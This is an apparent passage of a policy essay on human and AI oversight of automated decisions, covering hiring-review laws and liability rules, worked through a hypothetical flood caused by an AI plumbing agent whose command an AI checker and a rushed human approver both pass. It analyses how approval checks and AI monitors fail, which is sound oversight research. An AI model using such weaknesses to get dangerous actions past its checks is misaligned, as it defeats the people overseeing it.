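California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter does all this, California's rules don't cover the software, but in Colorado the recruiter's employer would still have to rebut a presumption.

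### What the records can show

Time records are more useful for exposing a bad review than for proving a good one. If the recruiter spent 15 seconds on each application, all 200 would take 50 minutes, and a log showing this would be hard to explain. Ten minutes on each would be more reassuring, but people can spend that time looking in the wrong place, as many programmers did in the experiment with hidden defects.

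A record of what was on the recruiter's screen has a similar limit. It can show that the recruiter never opened the applicant's references, which would be damaging, but it can't show that a recruiter who opened them thought about them.

Written authority can also be misleading if managers punish people for using it. McClune argues that companies penalise the person who overrides the system. The alleged naviHealth target for matching the software's projections would be an extreme case. An employer that wanted to prove its recruiters' authority should therefore produce their performance targets and examples of people who disagreed with the software and suffered no consequences.

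The rate of disagreement depends on how good the software is, so it is less objective than it looks. Suppose the software is wrong about 5% of applicants and the recruiter catches every mistake. The recruiter should disagree about 10 times in 200 cases, and would almost never have no disagreements. If the software is wrong about only 1% and the recruiter catches half of those mistakes, the expected number of disagreements is one, and the chance of none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a recruiter who never disagrees may be accepting the software's results without review, or may be reasonably careful but have good software and only 200 cases.

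An employer could also fake disagreement with the checker. If recruiters advanced one in twenty low-scoring applicants at random, the records would show a healthy-looking 5% override rate even though nobody had reviewed the applications.

Planted cases avoid both problems. The employer could add 40 invented applications that meet every requirement of the job but carry a low score, and count how many the recruiters accept. Giving the same applications to other recruiters without the scores would show how many of the misses are due to the scores. If recruiters accept 34 without the scores and 12 with them, the scores account for most of the missed applicants. None of the four laws expressly requires such a test, although it would be more informative than a time log or a job description.

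### Adding another AI checker

Suppose the employer worries that its recruiter's review is too cursory, and buys a second AI system to check the first. Under the GDPR and its British counterpart, this does not make the decision any less automated, because the second system adds no human review. If the recruiter sees both scores, they are more tempted to follow them, and the employer may find it harder to show that the recruiter thought independently. The two systems may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar hiring records.

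In Colorado, the second score would probably create its own presumption. The state's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required employers to tell rejected applicants what role any human reviewers and other automated systems played. In one of its examples, two people review software's recommendation against promoting a developer, and the employer must still send that explanation. So adding human or automated review doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the law.

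Colorado's law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. That makes sense for a program that sorts applications by date, but the exclusion could also cover a program that writes summaries and leaves out an applicant's strengths.

A second checker is more useful to the employer if it works after the recruiter has decided. It could search the rejections for applicants who seem to meet the requirements and send them to a different recruiter, without showing either score. Used this way, the checker could only add human review, and every rejection the second recruiter reversed would be evidence that the first score was not final. The ScreenTrustCAD study used a similar arrangement for mammograms.

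The AI Act might still treat this second checker as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that look for deviations from earlier human decisions without replacing the human assessment, but not systems that profile people, which a checker that evaluates applicants almost certainly does. An AI system that monitors the recruiters and rates their work would also be high-risk, because the Act covers AI used to evaluate employees in this way. A simple log of times and overrides would not be, because it isn't AI.

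When a rejected applicant in Colorado asks for a human review, the reviewer is not allowed to use AI, so a second AI checker is no help. Employers may have trouble enforcing that rule even on their own staff. McClune recounts a report that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to produce what were supposed to be human judgements of AI.

### Do oversight rules protect the software?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that these policies assume, without support from the evidence, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. Requiring oversight that people can't provide makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt, and when the tool fails, its makers and the agency that bought it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

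In the hiring example, suppose the software undervalues people who have taken time off to care for relatives. If no recruiter were involved, the employer would have to defend the software's scoring. But when a recruiter's name is on every rejection, the employer can say that a person considered each application, and the vendor can say that its product only made suggestions. SCHUFA tried a defence like the vendor's.

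The Court of Justice rejected it, so oversight rules do not always protect the developer. The AI Act also gives developers duties, and Mondaq reports that Colorado divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to fault. Green's argument is stronger against rules that remove other protections when a person meaningfully reviews the decision, as in the UK and California. There, an employer benefits legally from a review that looks meaningful, even if it helps nobody.

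One reply to Green is that lawmakers can make oversight testable. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft, proposes keeping records of what human reviewers considered. These records would make a 15-second review easier to expose. Planted cases would go further by measuring whether the review can change the outcome.

Green would probably accept much of this reply. The same article proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen after a bad result. If recruiters rescue only 12 of 40 planted applicants, Green's approach would rule out using the software that way. An employer subject to these four laws might instead retrain its recruiters, record the retraining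 and carry on. A test without a required pass mark could even strengthen the false reassurance that worries Green.

Some financial regulators also doubt that putting a person in the loop is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important.

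Their position makes sense when a bank makes too many decisions, or makes them too quickly, for anyone to examine each one. A firm that answers for its results can spend on whichever check catches the most errors, including a better AI checker, instead of paying people to click through approvals. The comparison of coding agents' permission prompts with an automated classifier supports this for routine commands. An executive who answers for the whole system also controls staffing, targets and the choice of software, which the recruiter does not.

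But overall accountability helps the applicant who scored 34 less. An employer can have excellent average results and still be wrong about this person, who can't know that unless someone explains the decision and is willing to reconsider it. The British approach comes closest to separating these two purposes because it lets software make most decisions and gives people a right to human intervention when they object. Its weakness is that it relies on rejected applicants to find the mistakes.

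## Proposals for dividing liability among the layers

A legal test of whether someone really reviewed a decision does not determine who pays when every layer gets it wrong. Suppose a company that manages apartment buildings uses an AI agent to run the plumbing. The agent detects low water pressure and proposes opening a valve, but it has no information that a plumber has closed the valve to repair the pipe behind it. Another company's AI checker passes the command. An employee who has already approved 200 commands that day approves this one in four seconds. Water floods the house next door and does $100,000 of damage.

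Assume that a court would divide the fault like this:

- 40% to the employer, which sent the employee more commands than anyone could read and never put the plumbers' repair list on the approval screen
- 30% to the agent's developer
- 20% to the checker's developer
- 10% to the employee

These shares are invented, and a real court could easily choose others. The neighbour is blameless and has lost property rather than just money, which matters because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss.

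### The employee who clicked

The simplest claim is that the employee was negligent. If so, both the employee and the employer are liable, and the neighbour would sue the employer, which is more likely to have the money or insurance to pay the $100,000.

As in the earlier coding example, this claim fails if almost anyone would have missed the problem after so many approvals. The neighbour then has to show that the employer was itself careless.

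There is a reasonable case for holding the approver responsible, since the employee was the last person who could have stopped the command, and someone who can never be blamed has less reason to look. The main objection comes from Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system and its makers, at the expense of the nearest person. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for failing to notice that a valve was stuck open. A light on their panel had gone out, but this showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not that it had closed.

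Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software misclassified her. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Htin treats the driver's inattention as the predictable result of watching a system that usually works. That is partly right, but the driver was streaming a television show, which is a worse lapse than becoming less alert. The employee who clicked through 200 commands is a clearer example, because the employer had set a pace that made careful reading impossible.

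### The employer, for the whole process

A second approach makes the employer liable for any harm its process causes, whoever made the mistake. The employer chose the agent, bought the checker and decided how many commands one person would approve, and it can change all of these. Anyone harmed has one obvious defendant and does not have to work out which layer failed.

The employer would pay the neighbour $100,000 and could then try to recover $50,000 from the two developers, but its contracts may prevent that. If the checker costs $500 a month and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the employer would recover only $6,000 of the vendor's $20,000 share. The main objection is therefore that the developers may have little reason to improve their products, apart from the risk of losing customers.

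Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrower version, which would apply joint and several liability to people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under that rule, the victim can collect the whole loss from any defendant who is partly at fault, and that defendant has to pursue the others for their shares. In the mock-jury experiment, some of the blame that people first placed on the AI ended up with the victim or the user. Joint and several liability would limit the harm to a victim when jurors shift blame from a rich deployer to a user with no money, but it wouldn't help when they shift it to the victim.

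### Fault where there was real control

An employer that controls the pace of work may still have little control over the software. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spanish and French law. In this proposal, an operator's fault depends on whether they had a material ability to control the process and actually used it. Control has four conditions:

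- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

The employee in the example could have stopped the command by clicking "no". But the repair list was not on the screen, and at 200 commands a day the employee had little real chance to disagree. Silva Urdaneta's approach would probably clear the employee of liability. The employee's 10% would not automatically move to the employer or a developer, because a court would still have to identify who controlled the conditions that mattered. In this case it was mostly the employer, so its share would probably rise to 50%.

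A court would also have to find that the poor review caused the harm. If a proper review would have caught 40% of commands like this one, the neighbour would get nothing for the missing review under the usual rule, which requires proof that it more likely than not caused the flood. Some courts instead compensate people for the loss of a chance, which here would be worth $40,000. An employer could argue that an ordinary review would not have helped, because Anthropic's testers stopped so few dangerous commands. Evidence that people review badly can therefore make it harder to sue over a missing review.

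Assigning liability according to control avoids punishing people for failing at an impossible job. But it can leave the injured person without compensation if control was so divided that no single party had enough to be held liable, or if the court cannot tell who did.

Htin tries to make the test more concrete by specifying what each company must do. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned a person to oversee the system without both designing the job around what people can manage and training that person for the system's failures. A developer would have to show that its product was robust and could be overseen. If the product caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both companies would have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

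For the level of care, Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the flood has a 10% chance of happening in a year, and putting the repair list on the approval screen would cost $1,000 a year and halve that chance. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $5,000 (5% × $100,000), so the employer was negligent not to take it. Sending a plumber to inspect the pipe before every command might cost $80,000 a year, so leaving that out would be reasonable.

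The evidence for some of the duties Htin proposes is weak. Htin recommends "friction", such as making judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, but in the experiments with heart sounds and mammograms, committing to an answer first gave people little protection from wrong AI advice. The standard for developers also relies heavily on documentation. A developer could follow every step of a risk-management framework and still sell a checker that misses 40% of dangerous commands. Requiring the developer to publish and defend that miss rate would reveal more than the paperwork would.

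### A defective checker under the EU's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, unlike the approaches described so far, lets the neighbour collect from the checker's developer without showing that anybody was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A developer is liable as a manufacturer if its software is defective and the defect causes damage. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

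A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court judging whether it is defective must take into account its failure to do so. This factor fits AI checkers well, because a checker that passes a harmful command has failed in much the same way as a smoke alarm that doesn't sound in a fire.

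Not every miss is a defect, because people aren't entitled to expect perfection. Nor is an older product defective merely because a better one exists. A checker that misses 1% of flood-causing commands would probably pass, while one that misses half of them would be hard to defend. Between those figures, much would depend on what the developer had led people to expect. The developer cannot avoid liability to the neighbour through its contract with the employer.

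The Directive also eases the neighbour's burden of proof. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. Htin emphasises a further presumption for technically complex products. If the neighbour shows that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, the developer has to disprove it.

If the flood happened in an EU country and the checker was defective, the neighbour could claim the full $100,000 from the checker's developer. The employee's careless approval would not reduce that amount, because a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even when someone else's act contributed to the damage. If the agent was also defective, each developer would be liable for the whole loss, and the two could then divide it between themselves.

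The best argument for this approach is that the neighbour can't inspect either product and shouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside it. The approach's main weakness is its narrow scope. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, including injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. In the earlier coding example, the client whose business records the agent deleted would get nothing under the Directive. The Directive also doesn't apply to the employer that rushed the approvals, unless the employer had substantially modified the software.

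A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The client with the deleted records therefore has to rely on national law, which may provide neither the disclosure nor the presumption. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for EU legislation after incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before any product was on sale.

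### Dividing the bill by fault

Under the Directive, the maker of one defective layer can be liable for the whole loss. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead divides liability by relative fault, but only for discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated tool materially influenced. It would not cover the flood, but its method can be applied to the example. The law divides fault only between deployers and developers, so if the employee's share counts as the employer's, the agent's developer would pay $30,000, the checker's developer $20,000 and the employer $50,000.

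Each company pays for its own contribution, which seems fair. But somebody has to prove each company's share, and the victim doesn't recover the share of a defendant who can't pay. The Colorado law creates no new joint and several liability. If the checker's developer has gone bankrupt and no other rule applies, the neighbour collects only $80,000.

The law also makes a developer liable only when the deployer used its tool in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. If the checker's manual limited it to office software, its developer might owe nothing for a flood. This gives developers a reason to be clear about what their products cannot do, but also to write manuals that cover few uses. Because advertised uses count too, a company cannot safely advertise a checker for every purpose and then disclaim most of them in the manual.

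For these discrimination claims, a contract can't make one company cover damages that result from the other's own acts, although both can buy insurance. The $6,000 cap in the earlier example may still apply, since limiting one company's liability to the other is different from promising to cover the other's damages.

### A pool, with the burden of proof reversed

The neighbour may not be able to prove anyone's share, because the companies hold the logs. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes borrowing from the US "superfund" law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor has to show how much of the harm it did not cause. In the flood case, the employer would need records of how quickly its staff approved commands, and the developers would need records of what information their systems had. A company that kept no records might have to pay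 the full $100,000 and try to recover the others' shares from them.

This gives every layer a reason to keep good logs. It may also favour large companies with the best records and experts, regardless of fault. Three expert investigations could cost more than a $100,000 loss.

Hilbert also mentions compensation funds, which avoid most of this work. The United States taxes each dose of vaccine and uses the money to compensate people for injuries. About 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. If one in 100,000 AI agent subscriptions led to a $100,000 loss each year, an annual fee of $1 per subscription would cover the losses, before administrative costs. But under a flat fee, careful developers pay as much as careless ones. Hilbert presents such funds as an addition to fault-based liability, which seems the right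 role for them.

### Making the developer pay

Some American proposals focus on the companies that build the most advanced models. On November 19, 2026, three members of Congress released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties among the bill's measures, and says states could adopt stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

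If that became law and covered the agent's model, the model's developer would owe the neighbour $100,000. That developer might be a fourth company, since many firms build agents on someone else's model. It is much less clear whether the checker's developer would owe anything, because the checker only failed to stop another system from acting against the neighbour.

The strongest arguments for this rule are that a model's developer can fix a dangerous behaviour once for all its customers, and that a bystander like the neighbour never agreed to the risk. The main objection is that the developer can't see the plumbers' repair list or slow down the approvals. The employer has the cheapest remedy but may have little reason to use it unless it is also liable.

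Other proposals differ in whom they would hold liable. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, would allow joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers, with shares that reflect what each contributed. It would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. The institute has also drafted a strict liability bill that would cover only catastrophic harms.

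### One doctrine or several

The table shows who would owe the neighbour money under each approach, before the companies make claims against one another. It uses the assumed fault shares and counts the employee's share as the employer's.

| Approach | Agent's developer | Checker's developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee was negligent | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Employer answers for the whole process | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
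| Fault follows real control | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| EU product liability, only the checker defective | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Relative fault | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Superfund model | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| SAFE AI Act draft, if it covers the agent | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

The third row assumes that each defendant pays only its own share, a rule that varies by country. Real claims can also combine approaches. For example, a neighbour in the EU could sue the checker's developer for a defect and the employer for negligence, but could not collect twice.

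In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that different uses and harms of AI should fall under different rules, such as negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation. Over the centuries, courts have moved from many specialised rules towards a more uniform standard of care, and they think AI calls for a move back. They reject treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service, or giving all of it immunity.

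They also think courts can often manage without knowing how an AI reached its decision. In the flood case, a court can ask whether 200 approvals a day was a reasonable workload, or whether the checker was safe enough, without examining the inside of either model. Their approach suits layered systems because the layers fail in different ways. The employer's failure looks like negligence and the checker's like a product defect. But the parties may spend a lot of time arguing about which rule applies, and a company that doesn't know which rule it faces will find it harder to buy insurance. Abraham and Sharkey consider the availability of insurance when deciding how much liability is reasonable.

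Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more confident that existing categories are adequate, because AI systems mostly resemble other products. One adjustment Herbosch proposes is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help the neighbour considerably in the United States, where courts usually apply strict liability to manufacturing defects but often not to design defects.

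### Who can prevent the flood cheaply?

Economists judge rules for dividing liability mainly by the precautions they encourage. Htin cites Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In a layered system, several parties may be able to reduce the risk cheaply, and each of them needs an incentive to do so.

Suppose each company in the flood case can take one precaution. The agent's developer can make the agent look for open repairs, the checker's developer can make the checker block commands to valves under repair, and the employer can put the repair list on the approval screen. The risk of a flood starts at 10% a year, and each precaution costs $1,000 a year and halves the remaining risk.

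| Precautions taken | Annual cost of precautions | Expected flood damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| One | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Two | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| Three | $3,000 | $1,250 | $4,250 |

All three precautions are worth taking. If a rule fixed the shares at 30% for the agent's developer, 20% for the checker's developer and 50% for the employer, however careful they had been, the employer would take its precaution, because it would spend $1,000 to save half of $5,000. A second precaution would cut the expected damage by another $2,500, but the agent's developer would save only $750 by taking it, and the checker's developer only $500. Neither would spend $1,000 to save that much, so the total would stay at $6,000. The total would also be $6,000 if the agent's developer had to pay for every flood. It would take its own precaution, but the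 other two would have no reason to take theirs unless it could persuade or pay them to.

A rule based on fault does better if courts can identify the right precautions. If one company skips its precautions while the other two take theirs, the chance of a flood is 2.5%. The careless company saves $1,000 but, as the only party at fault, faces an expected bill of $2,500. Even if it had to pay only for the extra floods it caused, the expected bill would be $1,250. So all three companies take care, and the total cost falls to $4,250. Relative fault works the same way, provided a careful company's share drops to zero. The problem would return if courts fixed shares by custom or company size.

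The drawback is that the neighbour has no one to sue for the floods that still happen when everyone has been careful (one every 80 years, on these figures). A compensation fund could pay the neighbour and then recover the money from any company that had been careless. This combination would compensate victims without removing the reason to take care, although someone would still have to investigate fault.

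The employee, by contrast, would need three hours and 20 minutes to read each of the 200 commands for one minute, which is a burdensome precaution for someone with other work to do. A $100,000 liability would deter a person with $20,000 no more than a $20,000 liability would. The employer can give the employee a more proportionate reason to be careful and can also reduce the number of commands.

### Does a second checker count as care?

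The employer in the example would surely point out that it had bought a checker from an independent company and still had a person approve every command. That is some evidence of care, but it is much stronger if the employer had measured how many dangerous commands both checks missed, because an untested layer may add very little.

Each party can also use the others as a reason to do less. In the earlier example with 50 dangerous items, a checker that caught 80% of them cut the number getting through from 15 to 8, even though the human reviewer had largely stopped looking. But suppose the agent's developer drops a safeguard because its customers have checkers, and the agent then proposes 100 dangerous commands instead of 50. Now 16 get through, one more than before the checker was added.

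The earlier guarantee applied to a blocking filter that has a lower miss rate than the person, and it assumed that the number of errors reaching the filter stayed the same. If companies further up the chain also become less careful, more errors may reach the filter, and even a good filter can make the whole system worse.

Courts generally don't excuse a careless party because someone later failed to catch the mistake, if that failure was foreseeable. Given the published research on approval fatigue, a developer could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a person clicking through a prompt. The same reasoning applies to an employer that relies on a checker whose maker publishes its miss rate. The Colorado General Assembly adopted a similar principle in a law under which using an automated tool is not a defence to liability for the decisions it covers. A second checker should therefore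 count in a company's favour only for the risk it removes, and should not justify dropping an earlier precaution that was still worthwhile.

### Does being answerable make people more careful?

All of these arguments assume that people and companies respond to liability by taking more care. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a version of this assumption on individuals in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an unreliable automated aid. They told some participants they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of it.

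People made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for how fast they responded or how well they kept the aircraft on target. They seem to have put their effort into whatever they expected to answer for. This is more encouraging than Skitka's experiments on instructions and pairs, where nothing reduced the number of events people missed when the aid failed to flag them.

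Experienced professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In a related 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots held accountable by the researchers did not do significantly better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers could not assign that feeling at random, so pilots who were already more careful may simply have felt more responsible.

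Legal liability is also a much weaker signal than the one in the laboratory. The students knew they would have to explain themselves shortly after the session. The employee with 200 commands to approve will almost certainly never be sued over any of them, and any lawsuit may come years later. It would also concern a bad outcome rather than the quality of the review, so the employee may choose whatever is easiest to defend, as radiologists seemed to when an AI's alarm would stay on file.

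Liability is therefore more likely to make reviewers careful indirectly, by changing how their employer manages them. An employer that expects to pay for floods could hold its reviewers accountable for accuracy by checking a sample of their approvals and discussing mistakes with them within days. If it instead counts how many commands they clear in an hour, as Cigna counted cases on its scorecards, it makes them accountable for speed, and the experiment gives no reason to expect fewer floods.
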